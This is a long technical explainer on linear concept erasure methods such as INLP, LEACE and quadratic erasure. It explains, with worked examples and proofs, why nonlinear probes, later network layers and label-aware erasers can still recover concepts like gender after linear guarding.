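# Recovery of linearly erased concepts by nonlinear probes and later layers

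## What linear erasure removes and what it guarantees

Linear concept erasure methods edit the vectors inside a neural network so that no linear predictor can extract a chosen concept, such as the gender of the person a text describes or the part of speech of a word. The best of these methods come with a proof that they work. Researchers still often recover the erased concept with a nonlinear predictor, in a later layer of the same network, or from the answers of a classifier trained on the edited vectors. This is compatible with the proof, which concerns the average position of each group of examples in the vector space and so guarantees less than the word "erasure" suggests.

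### Representations, concepts and probes

Each layer of a neural network computes a vector of numbers, called a representation, for the input or for each token (a word or piece of a word) in it. In the standard size of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, each vector has 768 entries. A concept, written Z, is any labelled property of the input that somebody wants to erase.

For example, in *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 biographies from a public crawl of the web. They took a binary gender label from the pronouns and trained classifiers to predict which of 28 occupations each person had, using the text after the sentence that states it. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) ran nearly all of these biographies through BERT and kept the last-layer vector for a marker at the start of each text. In this example, the representation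 X is that vector, Z is gender, and occupation is what the user of the vectors wants to know.

A probe is a classifier that predicts a concept from representations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the entries of the representation vector x plus a constant, aᵀx + b, so its decision boundary is flat. Logistic regression turns this score into a probability. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe computes many such sums, applies a simple nonlinear function to each (such as setting negative values to zero), and takes a weighted sum of the results. The nonlinear step allows the decision boundary to bend around groups of points.

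That flexibility makes MLP results harder to interpret. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes a control that Hewitt and Liang devised in 2019. They gave words random labels, which a probe can predict only by memorising them, and compared the probe's accuracy on these labels with its accuracy on the real ones. The gap tended to be large for linear probes and small for nonlinear ones. An MLP's accuracy at recovering an erased concept is therefore evidence about the representation only if the MLP is tested on fresh examples, and ideally with a control of this kind. Belinkov also discusses Pimentel and colleagues, who argued, however, that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a representation contains. Their point has some force for erasure, since a person trying to recover gender has no reason to use only linear methods.

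### Why people erase concepts, and why linearly

One motive for erasure is to reduce gender bias in classifiers. In the biographies test set of De-Arteaga and colleagues, women made up 14.6% of the surgeons. A classifier that used only which words occur in a biography recognised 71% of the male surgeons but 54.5% of the female ones, so women were only 11.6% of the surgeons it classified correctly. A recruiter relying on it would have made the imbalance worse. Deleting first names, pronouns and titles narrowed such gaps but didn't close them. On a balanced sample, where guessing gives 50%, one classifier still predicted gender from the cleaned text with 65.5% accuracy, and a neural network reached 68.2%. Too many ordinary words correlate with gender for anyone to delete them all, so erasure changes the representation instead.

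Interpretability researchers erase a concept to see how the model behaves without it. Others erase concepts to protect privacy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies hospitals that share representations of chest X-rays instead of the images. The recipients are supposed to detect collapsed lungs, but they could also infer whether a patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment.

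Earlier work often trained the network against an adversary, a second network trained to extract the concept while the first was trained to prevent it. Ravfogel and colleagues objected that such training is notoriously difficult and requires a main task to train for. They also cited Elazar and Goldberg's 2018 finding that new classifiers of the same architecture could often still extract an attribute that seemed protected. Linear methods don't retrain the network, and their guarantees can be proved. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) calls stopping linear classifiers the more tractable aim, and many papers have settled for it.

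The linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent concepts as linear subspaces, also gave some reason to hope that linear methods would be enough. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) cites experiments that intervene on model internals as empirical support for the hypothesis. If the hypothesis held strictly for a concept, with nothing about it stored in any other form, removing the subspace would remove the concept.

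### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel and colleagues called their method iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It begins by training a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. The classifier's weights form a vector w, and its score depends on x only through the component of x along w. INLP deletes that component from every vector by multiplying with the matrix

P = I − wwᵀ/‖w‖²,

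where I is the identity matrix. Afterwards wᵀPx = 0 for every x, so this classifier has nothing left to work with. (The nullspace in the name is the set of vectors on which the classifier's weights give zero.) Another linear classifier may still succeed, because gender usually correlates with many directions at once. So one trains a new classifier on the projected vectors, deletes its direction too, and repeats until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the more common label.

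On word embeddings, which are fixed vectors for single words, a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-biased and female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds, though a small MLP could still tell most of them apart. The BERT biographies took 300 rounds. With two labels, each round removes one dimension, so the procedure removed 300 of the 768, and accuracy at predicting occupation fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. Some of this loss came from a stricter aim, since Ravfogel and colleagues trained each round's classifier on the members of a single occupation.

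Most of INLP's rounds look unnecessary for plain linear guarding. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) replaced the loop with one projection that removes the direction between the two class means. On the word embeddings, this guarded about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the neighbourhoods of other words less.

### Linear guardedness and the equal-means theorem

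*LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem that explains why one direction is enough. Ravfogel and colleagues had defined guarding by accuracy, requiring that no linear classifier beat the majority guess. *LEACE* defines it by loss instead. A representation X linearly guards Z if no predictor of the form aᵀx + b achieves a lower expected loss on Z than the best constant guess, whichever convex loss is used. A loss is convex if the loss at an average score never exceeds the average of the losses. The log loss of logistic regression, squared error and the hinge loss of support vector machines are all convex. The best constant guess ignores x, and under log loss it gives each label a probability equal to its share of the population.

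The theorem states that X linearly guards Z exactly when every class has the same mean representation. Equivalently, the covariance between X and Z is zero.

For two classes the proof is short. Code the label as 0 or 1, let p be the share of class 1, and let m₁ and m₀ be the class means. Then

Cov(X, Z) = E[XZ] − E[X]E[Z] = p·m₁ − p(p·m₁ + (1 − p)m₀) = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀).

Both classes occur, so p(1 − p) is positive and the covariance vanishes only when the means coincide.

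If both classes have the same mean m, any linear predictor aᵀx + b has an average score of aᵀm + b in each class. Because the loss is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the average loss within a class is at least the loss at the average score. Replacing every score with the constant aᵀm + b therefore cannot raise the average loss in either class, so no linear predictor beats the best constant.

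If the class means differ, a linear predictor can beat the best constant guess, so X does not guard Z. To show this for log loss, let c be the best constant score and replace it with c + t(m₁ − m₀)ᵀx. At t = 0, the expected loss changes at the rate −p(1 − p)‖m₁ − m₀‖². This rate is negative, so a small positive t gives a lower expected loss than the constant guess. With more than two classes, the same reasoning applies, using one 0-or-1 indicator for each class.

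*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) uses a related definition. It restricts the predictors to a family V, such as log-linear models (those that apply a softmax or logistic function to linear scores), and defines V-information as how much the best predictor in V reduces log loss compared with the best constant guess. The paper calls a representation guarded when its V-information about Z is smaller than some ε. If the class means are equal, the V-information for log-linear models is zero.

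### LEACE

The theorem turns erasure into a clean optimisation problem. Among all affine maps that bring the covariance with Z to zero, find the one that changes the vectors least, in expected squared distance. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the solution in closed form:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean representation, and W is the pseudoinverse of Σ^(1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of X. A pseudoinverse, marked ⁺, equals the ordinary inverse when one exists. Multiplying by W whitens the data, meaning that it rescales the space so that every direction in which the data vary has variance 1. W⁺ undoes the whitening. P is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of WΣ_XZ, where Σ_XZ is the covariance between X and Z. In whitened coordinates, this space contains the directions in which the class means differ, and with k classes it has at most k − 1 dimensions.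 The formula centres the vector, whitens it, isolates the part that lies in this space, converts that part back to the original coordinates and subtracts it from the original vector.

The map achieves its aim because P leaves WΣ_XZ unchanged. The covariance after erasure is Σ_XZ − W⁺PWΣ_XZ = Σ_XZ − W⁺WΣ_XZ = 0.

A two-dimensional example shows how whitening reduces the change that erasure makes to the data. Let two equally common classes have means (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and let the whole population have variance 2 in each coordinate and covariance 1 between them. Projecting out the line between the means sets the first coordinate to zero, which makes an average squared change of 2. LEACE instead replaces the first coordinate with the best linear guess from the second, sending (x₁, x₂) to (x₂/2, x₂), which reduces the average squared change to 1.5. Both maps bring the two class means together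 at the origin. LEACE can keep the part of x₁ that x₂ predicts because x₂ has the same mean in both classes.

Fitting LEACE requires labels, but applying it does not, since r depends on x alone. EleutherAI's *oracle leace*, a post from the research group behind the method, describes a variant that also takes each example's true label, and warns that it can increase the information available to nonlinear predictors. Ordinary LEACE cannot add information about Z, because a fixed function of x contains no more information about Z than x does. Belrose and colleagues also applied LEACE at every layer of a language model, a procedure they called concept scrubbing.

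### What the guarantee leaves open

If the class means of X are equal, every linear score has the same average in each class. Independence of X and Z is a much stronger condition because it requires the whole distribution of X to be the same for men and women. Two groups can have the same mean but differ in spread or shape, and a nonlinear predictor can use that difference.

Even for linear predictors, the guarantee covers loss but not accuracy, because accuracy is not convex in the score. Suppose everyone in one class scores 0, and in the other class nine in ten score −1 and one in ten scores 9. Both classes average 0, yet a cut-off at −0.5 classifies 95% of a balanced population correctly. Logistic regression would not find this cut-off, because after LEACE the best-fitting score on the same data is a constant. He and colleagues point out that checking LEACE with a linear probe on the data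 used to fit it gives chance performance by construction, so the check is no evidence about new data. On new data, the class means match only approximately. For a strong initial signal, the squared gap between them in whitened coordinates scales with d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of examples used for fitting.

The guarantee also holds for the population as a whole and may fail inside its parts. Ravfogel and colleagues pointed out that a dataset can guard gender overall while a classifier still recovers it among the nurses. He and colleagues proved that with a binary task and a binary concept this is often unavoidable. Take only surgeons and nurses. Let q be the share of surgeons, c₁ and c₀ the covariances between X and gender among surgeons and among nurses, ρ₁ and ρ₀ the shares of women in the two occupations, and μ₁ and μ₀ their mean representations. Then

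Cov(X, Z) = (1 − q)c₀ + q·c₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀).

Erasure makes the left side zero. If the shares of women differ and the two occupations still have different means, the last term is not zero, so the within-occupation covariances must cancel it. The means must differ for linear predictors to learn anything about occupation. Gender then remains linearly decodable among the surgeons, the nurses or both. In the chest X-rays, about 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, against 11% of those without. After LEACE, an attacker looking at the whole dataset did worse at finding tubes than someone who knew only the diagnosis, but the tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

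### Decoding, use and disclosure

A probe's accuracy in decoding a concept is a poor guide to whether the network uses that concept. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to remove linguistic properties from BERT's final representations, then measured how well BERT predicted words. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

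| Property | Directions removed | Linear probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after INLP | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech (45 classes) | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Syntactic dependency (41 classes) | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

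A linear probe found the starts of phrases easily, but removing them did not harm BERT's word prediction. Removing part of speech hurt it far more than the random control did. The dependency result is weak evidence, since INLP had deleted 738 of 768 dimensions by then and random deletion did almost as much damage. The phrase result does not quite prove that BERT does not use phrase boundaries at this point, because INLP removed only their linear form and the word-prediction step might use a nonlinear one.

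A model can also use information that probes barely recover. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects, and swapped internal vectors between runs to see which ones changed the answer. Swapping some middle-layer vectors changed the count, although probes recovered little count information from them. Probes were highly accurate on the final-layer vectors for the same objects, but swapping those vectors did not change the answer.

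A recruiter may see only the predicted occupation, which can keep gender hidden even when an MLP could decode it from the underlying representation. If X and Z were independent, nothing computed from X alone could reveal Z, by the data-processing inequality. In their work on log-linear guardedness, Ravfogel and colleagues point out that this inequality does not generally hold for V-information. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a log-linear classifier's two-way decision cannot leak a guarded binary concept. With more than two classes, they constructed classifiers whose predictions recover the concept completely. This is possible because choosing the class with the highest score is a nonlinear step. Earlier work had assumed that a linear final layer made such recovery impossible.

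## How a concept survives when class means are equal

Suppose a representation has a single entry, x, which equals −1 or 1 with equal probability in class 0, and −3 or 3 with equal probability in class 1. Both classes have mean 0, so x linearly guards the class label. But a probe that uses the absolute value of x can tell the classes apart without error.

One layer of a neural network is enough to do this. Let ReLU be the function that sets negative values to zero, and let

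h(x) = ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(−x − 2).

At x = 1 the two arguments are −1 and −3, so h is 0. At x = 3 they are 1 and −5, so h is 1. By symmetry, h is also 0 at x = −1 and 1 at x = −3. The layer has therefore turned a difference in spread into a difference in means, which are 0 and 1 for h, and a linear probe that reads h makes no mistakes.

The weights do not have to be chosen carefully. ReLU(x) averages 0.5 in class 0 and 1.5 in class 1, and ReLU(x − c) gives the classes different means for any c between −3 and 3. A linear layer cannot make equal means differ, because the average of Wx + b depends only on the average of x. If LEACE equalises the means at one layer and a linear probe can detect the concept at the next, a nonlinear step between them must have made it linearly detectable again.

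Some linear scores remain informative even on x itself. A cut-off at 2 classifies 75% of the examples correctly, because it correctly classifies half of class 1 and all of class 0. He et al. point out that AUROC, the probability that a random member of one class scores higher than a random member of the other, can also differ from chance when the class means are equal. In the earlier example, where one class always scored 0 and the other scored either −1 or 9, the AUROC is 0.9.

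### Classes that differ only in variance

Real classes usually overlap. Suppose that two equally common classes follow normal distributions with mean 0, and that the variance is 1 in class 0 and 9 in class 1. The most accurate rule assigns each x to the class with the higher density there. After cancelling a common factor, class 1 has the higher density when

(1/3)·exp(−x²/18) > exp(−x²/2).

Taking logarithms gives (4/9)x² > ln 3, or |x| > 1.5·√(ln 3) ≈ 1.57. The rule correctly classifies the 88.4% of class 0 that falls inside this threshold and the 60.0% of class 1 that falls outside it, so its overall accuracy is about 74%. The best single cut-off on x reaches only 62%.

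The log-odds of class 1 are (4/9)x² − ln 3, which is a linear function of x². Logistic regression would therefore find the best rule if it were given x² as an extra input. An MLP has to approximate x² with straight pieces, which it can do easily.

This weakness gets worse with more dimensions. If a representation had ten independent entries of this kind, the best rule would compare the sum of their squares with 24.7 and would be about 99% accurate. The entries of real representations are correlated and their variances differ much less between classes, but there are hundreds or thousands of them.

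In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) looked for such differences in 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. The concepts were gender in the biographies, whether a response was safe, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each concept, they applied LEACE to vectors from each model's middle layer and trained a new MLP to recover the concept. Then they subtracted one class's covariance matrix from the other's, deleted the two directions in which the variances differed most, and trained another MLP. The accuracies are averages over the 13 models.

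| Concept | Majority guess | MLP after LEACE | MLP after LEACE and deletion of two directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% |
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% |

Two directions out of at least 896 accounted for nearly all the information about sycophancy that the MLPs could detect, but for little of what they detected about gender. The results also varied a lot between models. For safety, accuracy fell from 75.9% to chance in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only from 82.5% to 81.1% in Mistral-7B.

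The last column may overestimate the signal that lies beyond means and covariances, because the deletion leaves all the smaller variance differences in place, and the ten-entry example suggests that these could add up. But Avitan and colleagues found that deleting more directions of the same kind didn't reduce recovery further. The fall in accuracy is also ambiguous, because deleting a direction removes everything along it, including any difference in the shape of the distributions.

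### Quadratic erasure

Erasure can also match the classes' covariances as well as their means. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, call this quadratic erasure and prove a theorem that extends the equal-means result. A moment of order n is the average of a product of n entries of x, with repeats allowed. If the classes agree on all moments up to order N, no polynomial predictor of degree N achieves a lower expected convex loss than the best constant guess. The proof is the same as for linear predictors. A polynomial's average score within a class depends only on those moments, so it is equal in all classes. By Jensen's inequality, always predicting that average gives an expected loss no higher than the polynomial's. For common losses such as cross-entropy, the converse also holds.

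For N = 1, this is LEACE's guarantee. For N = 2, it covers every quadratic predictor, including the best rule for distinguishing the two normal distributions. A mean and a covariance matrix determine a normal distribution, so quadratic erasure would remove all class information from normally distributed data.

Two classes can have the same mean and variance and still be separable by a nonlinear probe. Suppose x is −1 or 1 with equal probability in class 0, while in class 1 it is 0 with probability 3/4 and −2 or 2 with probability 1/8 each. Both classes have mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0, so any polynomial of degree three or less has the same mean in both. The fourth moments differ, at 1 and 4, and the degree-four polynomial (x² − 1)² equals 0 throughout class 0 and at least 1 throughout class 1. A small ReLU network can separate the classes just as well by computing the distance between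 |x| and 1.

One could also match third and fourth moments, but the number of quantities to estimate grows quickly. A representation with 768 entries has 295,296 distinct second moments and about 76 million distinct third moments. Avitan and colleagues had only about 7,000 training examples per setting, so they stopped at covariances.

### Mutual information and usable information

In these examples, linear predictors learn nothing about the class from data that contain plenty of information about it. Two measures make the distinction precise. The first is mutual information,

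I(X; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | X).

Here H(Z) is the lowest log loss that a constant guess can achieve, and H(Z | X) is the lowest that any function of X can achieve. Mutual information is zero exactly when X and Z are independent. When the two classes are equally common, H(Z) is one bit. The mutual information is also one bit when X is ±1 in class 0 and ±3 in class 1, and about 0.27 bits for the normal distributions with variances 1 and 9.

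Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, introduced the other measure, V-information, which Ravfogel and colleagues later used to define guardedness. It allows only predictors from a chosen family V:

H_V(Z | X) = the infimum, over predictors f in V, of E[−log f(Z | X)]

I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X)

H_V(Z) is the lowest log loss that a predictor in V can achieve without any input. Xu and colleagues require V to contain predictors that ignore X, so V-information is never negative. V-information equals mutual information if V contains every possible predictor, and it is zero for both pairs of distributions if V contains only log-linear models. Giving those models x² as well raises it to the full 0.27 bits for the normal distributions.

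The two measures behave differently when a network processes its input further. Mutual information obeys the data-processing inequality, which states that

I(t(X); Z) ≤ I(X; Z)

for every function t. No amount of computation on X can add information about Z. Usable information can increase, however. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains as much information about its subject as the plain text does, although a reader can use almost none of it until someone decrypts it. The function h at the start of this section does the same on a small scale. It raises the information available to log-linear models from zero to one bit, while the mutual information stays at one bit throughout.

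Linear erasure protects a concept far less than encryption protects a message, since breaking a good cipher without the key takes an infeasible amount of computation and h needs only two ReLU units. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out more generally that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high mutual information but low usable information. Usable information depends on the predictors in V as much as on the representation.

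If the representation X were independent of the concept Z, every later layer computed from X alone would also be independent of Z. Equal class means are only guaranteed to stay equal under affine maps, so a guarantee at one layer may not hold at the next.

In practice, nobody can reliably measure the mutual information between a concept and a vector with hundreds of entries. Usable information is easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that an estimate from N examples typically has an error of order 1/√N, provided the family of probes is not too complex. Training a probe gives such an estimate. If the probe succeeds on fresh examples, the information is there, but if it fails, a different family or better training might still find it.

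After LEACE, an MLP trained by Avitan and colleagues predicted gender from the representations of one model, Gemma-3-12B, with 53.9% accuracy, no better than the majority guess. After they deleted two further directions, a new MLP reached 60.6%. Deleting directions cannot add information, and the first layer of an MLP can perform the deletion itself, so the deletion could not have raised the best accuracy an MLP could reach. The first MLP had evidently missed information about gender that was already there.

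### Erasers that use the true label

An eraser that receives each example's true label can linearly erase a concept with a smaller edit than LEACE, but the edited representations can contain far more information about the concept than the originals.

Let x be 0 or 1, and let the two classes be equally common. In class 0, x is 1 with probability 0.5, and in class 1 with probability 0.8. The best predictor guesses class 1 when x = 1 and class 0 when x = 0, and it is right 65% of the time. Adding 0.15 to every example in class 0 and subtracting 0.15 from every example in class 1 makes both means 0.65, so the result linearly guards the class. But the values in class 0 are then 0.15 and 1.15, while those in class 1 are −0.15 and 0.85. No value occurs in both classes, so a lookup table with four entries recovers the class every time. The mutual information between the value and the class has risen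 from 0.07 bits to 1 bit.

The erasure would appear successful under a linear probe trained in the usual way, because the probe can do no better than give every input the same score. Yet even a single cut-off is now more accurate than any classifier could be before the edit. Predicting class 0 for values above 1 and class 1 for the rest is correct 75% of the time.

This edit is an instance of oracle LEACE, which EleutherAI derived as the smallest change, in expected squared distance, that brings the covariance with Z to zero when the eraser knows the label. The general formula is

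X′ = X − Σ_XZ Σ_ZZ⁺ (Z − E[Z]),

where Σ_ZZ is the covariance matrix of the labels. In words, it fits a linear regression that predicts X from Z, subtracts the predictions and adds back the overall mean. For a binary concept it reduces to

X′ = X + (p − Z)(m₁ − m₀),

where p is the share of class 1 and m₁ and m₀ are the class means. With p = 0.5 and a gap of 0.3 between the means, this adds 0.15 to class 0 and subtracts 0.15 from class 1, exactly as above.

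The average squared change is 0.0225. Ordinary LEACE has only one dimension to work with here, so it must send both values of x to 0.65, which gives an average squared change of 0.2275. Smaller edits are usually preferable, but here the smaller edit leaves the concept fully recoverable, while LEACE's edit, about ten times as large, leaves nothing to recover.

Ordinary LEACE cannot leak in this way because its output depends only on x. If a man and a woman have identical vectors before erasure, they have identical vectors afterwards, so no predictor can tell them apart from those vectors. In the example, any function of x alone takes at most two values, and no predictor that uses it can beat 65%. Oracle LEACE, by contrast, sends x = 1 to 1.15 or 0.85 depending on the class. The data-processing inequality does not apply to it because X′ is a function of both X and Z.

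Statisticians have long used the same operation, called confound regression, to remove the influence of an unwanted variable from data. In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the unwanted variable is the label that a classifier must predict, which makes their test equivalent to probing for an erased concept. On two binary features from a heart disease dataset, the removal raised the AUROC of a decision tree (a classifier that applies a series of cut-offs) from 0.74 to 0.99 and shrank the tree from 117 nodes to 5. Subtracting a different mean in each class had given each binary feature four distinct values, as in the example above.

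Such a rise could come from a real signal that the removed influence had masked. To rule this out, Hamdan and colleagues shuffled the features in a dataset on bank customers so that they no longer contained any information about the label. A decision tree then had an AUROC of 0.48 without the removal and 0.99 with it, so the removal itself must have supplied the information. Across ten benchmark datasets, MLPs improved on seven after the removal, while linear models got worse, as expected.

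How much information leaks depends on how the data are distributed. If two classes follow normal distributions with equal variances, equalizing their means makes the distributions identical, so nothing leaks. In a simulation with 100 features unrelated to a continuous target, Hamdan and colleagues found no leakage when the features were normally distributed. When the features were skewed, the removal allowed a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) to explain 23% of the variance in the target. Rounding alone can also cause leakage. A normally distributed feature leaked nothing, but after it was rounded to one decimal place, a decision tree could use it to explain 70% of the variance. The entries of neural representations are continuous, so a separation as clean as in the binary example is unlikely, but they are not necessarily normally distributed.

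The removed variable can also be one that only correlates with the label. Hamdan and colleagues also trained a classifier to detect attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder from recordings of 126 people's speech. Removing depression scores, which correlate with the diagnosis, from the features raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.91, and it still reached 0.84 when the features were shuffled. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports that removing age, sex and education slightly improved the prediction of cognitive test scores from speech, and attributes this to the same kind of leak. This improvement is weaker evidence of a leak than a shuffling test, because it could also come from a signal that these variables had masked.

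### Matching whole distributions

Quadratic erasure has the same difficulty. Quirke and Belrose's exact method, QLEACE, applies a different affine map to each class, chosen to equalise means and covariances with the smallest possible edit. In one dimension, it moves every class to the overall mean and rescales it so that its standard deviation equals the average over the classes. For the normal distributions with variances 1 and 9, this average is 2, so QLEACE doubles every value in class 0 and multiplies every value in class 1 by 2/3, which makes the classes identical. It also makes the classes with values ±1 and ±3 identical, since all the values become ±2.

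QLEACE fails on the binary example. The values become 0.2 and 1.1 in class 0 and −0.25 and 0.875 in class 1, so the class is still obvious. Quirke and Belrose describe the same problem for images. Pixel values lie between fixed limits, so all images lie inside a cube with one dimension per pixel. QLEACE turns this cube into a differently slanted box for each class, and a network can learn to recognise the boxes.

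They also describe an approximate version, ALF-QLEACE, which does not use the label of the example it edits. It applies LEACE and then deletes the directions in which the class covariances differ most. Like LEACE, it cannot add information, but it leaves some quadratic information unless it deletes a large share of the directions. In one dimension, for example, an affine map that ignores the label scales both class variances by the same factor, so variances of 1 and 9 stay in the ratio 1 to 9 unless the map sends everything to a single point.

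Removing all the information requires giving every class the same distribution, and a deterministic map within each class cannot always do this. The binary example needs randomness. An eraser can change each 0 in class 0 to a 1 with probability 0.3, and each 1 in class 1 to a 0 with probability 0.1875. Then x is 1 with probability 0.65 in both classes, so neither a nonlinear probe nor a later layer can recover the label from it. This eraser uses the true label, as oracle LEACE does, but leaves no information about it because it matches the whole distribution and not only the mean.

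## Proofs about downstream linear classifiers

In their work on log-linear guardedness, Ravfogel and colleagues use an eraser h to edit the representation X. A downstream classifier computes linear scores from h(X) and outputs the highest-scoring label, Ŷ. They then ask whether a second classifier can predict the concept Z from Ŷ alone. Their proof that a two-label downstream classifier cannot leak a guarded concept depends on the measure of guardedness.

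### The theorem for two labels

With two labels, Ŷ is 1 if θᵀh(x) + φ > 0 and 0 otherwise. The goal is to show that if log-linear models can extract less than ε of V-information about Z from h(X), they can also extract less than ε from Ŷ. Ravfogel and colleagues proved this for a restricted family, δ-discretized log-linear models. A model in this family computes a probability for label 0 with the logistic function, then replaces it with a fixed number δ if it is at least ½ and with 1 − δ otherwise. With δ = 0.9, for example, the model always gives 90% to one label and 10% to the other.

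Write V^δ for this family. The theorem is:

If I_{V^δ}(h(X) → Z) < ε, then I_{V^δ}(Ŷ → Z) < ε.

The proof shows that for every discretized model on Ŷ, there is a discretized model on h(X) that gives the same outputs. A model on Ŷ has only two possible inputs. If its output is the same for both, a model on h(X) can match it with weights of zero. If its outputs differ, they change exactly where θᵀh(x) + φ changes sign, so a model on h(X) with weights θ or −θ can match it. The lowest loss achievable from h(X) is therefore no higher than the lowest achievable from Ŷ.

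The proof requires a binary concept and a binary task, and the second classifier must receive only the predicted label, not the score behind it. It assumes that no vector lies exactly on the decision boundary, which a tiny shift of φ can ensure in a finite dataset. Guardedness must hold in the population the classifier is used on. The theorem covers only one decision at a time. Two binary classifiers trained on the same vectors give up to four combinations of answers, and the proof does not limit how much a combination reveals about the concept. The theorem does hold however the classifier was trained and however closely its task is related to the concept.

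### What the rounding changes

Ravfogel and colleagues present the discretized family as a simplification, but it changes what guardedness means. A discretized model always gives the same probability to the label it prefers, so its log loss depends only on how often it is right. Let A be the highest accuracy that any cut-off on a linear score achieves, and let m be the share of the more common class. For δ above ½, a line of algebra gives

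I_{V^δ}(X → Z) = (A − m) · log(δ/(1 − δ)).

The premise of the theorem is therefore that no linear cut-off beats the majority guess by much. Equal class means don't guarantee this.

Suppose that x is always 0 in class 0, and is −2 or 2 with equal probability in class 1, and that the classes are equally common. Both means are 0, so LEACE would leave the data unchanged, and ordinary log-linear models have zero V-information about the class. But a cut-off at x = 1 separates half of class 1 from everything else, which classifies 75% of the examples correctly. With δ = 0.9, the V-information for discretized models is 0.25 · log₂ 9, or about 0.79 bits, so the theorem's premise fails badly and the theorem gives no guarantee in this case.

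The same data show that the theorem depends on the rounding and could not hold for ordinary log-linear models. Suppose the downstream classifier outputs Ŷ = 1 when x > 1. A quarter of the examples receive this label, and all of them belong to class 1. One in three of the remaining examples also belongs to class 1. A log-linear model with Ŷ as its input can therefore reduce its log loss from 1 bit to 0.69 bits. Passing the data through a two-label linear classifier thus raises the V-information for ordinary log-linear models from zero to 0.31 bits, which the theorem rules out for discretized models.

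A skewed distribution makes the failure more severe. Let x be −1 with probability 0.9 and 9 with probability 0.1 in class 0, and let class 1 be the mirror image, with x equal to 1 or −9. Both means are again 0, but a cut-off at 0 is right 90% of the time. More generally, if the rare value in class 0 has probability q and equals (1 − q)/q, the means stay equal and the accuracy is 1 − q. Accuracy this high requires extreme outliers, since the rare value must be 99 to reach 99%.

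*LEACE* proves that class means are equal exactly when every linear predictor satisfies "statistical parity". This result is easy to misread because the paper defines parity as an equal average score in every class, which doesn't guarantee equal selection rates. In the skewed example, the average score is 0 in both classes, but a classifier with its cut-off at 0 selects 90% of class 1 and 10% of class 0.

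### Balanced and unbalanced concepts

Ravfogel and colleagues also define guardedness by accuracy, requiring that no linear classifier beat the majority guess by ε or more. They motivate this definition with a classifier that always gives the correct label a probability only slightly above ½. It is never wrong, but its log loss is close to that of a constant guess. This is not quite an example of guarded data, because multiplying the classifier's weights by a large number drives its loss towards zero. The skewed distribution is an example, since it has zero V-information even though a cut-off is 90% accurate.

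From the accuracy definition they derive a bound on how much binary decisions can depend on the concept. Let P₁ and P₀ be the shares of the two concept classes that receive Ŷ = 1. If the classes are equally common, guessing that Z equals Ŷ is right with probability

½ + (P₁ − P₀)/2,

and the opposite guess is right with probability ½ − (P₁ − P₀)/2. Both guesses are linear cut-offs on h(X), so if none of these reaches ½ + ε, P₁ and P₀ differ by less than 2ε. Ravfogel and colleagues add up the differences for both labels and so state the bound as 4ε. The bound is as tight as it can be. In the skewed example, the best cut-off beats chance by 0.4, and the selection rates differ by 0.8.

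The bound requires the concept to be balanced over the whole dataset, though not within each occupation. Suppose that class 1 makes up only 10% of the population, and that x is 1 for half of class 1 and a tenth of class 0, and 0 for everyone else. People with x = 1 then include 5% of the population from class 1 and 9% from class 0, so no cut-off beats guessing class 0 for everybody, and the discretized V-information is zero. Yet a classifier that selects people with x = 1 selects members of class 1 five times as often as members of class 0. The theorem is true here, but its conclusion is too weak to be of much use. LEACE would edit these data because the class means differ (0.5 and 0.1), but it would leave the skewed data alone, so neither kind of guardedness implies the other.

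When the bound does apply, it also limits the classifier's accuracy. Suppose a concept is balanced, and the share of people with the positive label on a binary task differs by β between its two classes. If a classifier's selection rates differ by at most 2ε, its errors must account for the rest of the difference, so its overall error rate is at least (|β| − 2ε)/2. For example, if 80% of one group and 20% of the other are surgeons, a classifier whose decisions are independent of the group must misclassify at least 30% of people. This gives a quick check on claims about debiasing. If a classifier keeps nearly all its accuracy on a strongly gendered pair of occupations, its decisions must still depend on gender, whatever the eraser did to the class means.

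### When no cut-off works at all

If a concept is balanced and the premise holds exactly, so that no cut-off on any linear score predicts Z better than chance, then X and Z are independent. This follows from the accuracy formula above and a theorem that Harald Cramér and Herman Wold published in 1936, though Ravfogel and colleagues do not draw this conclusion.

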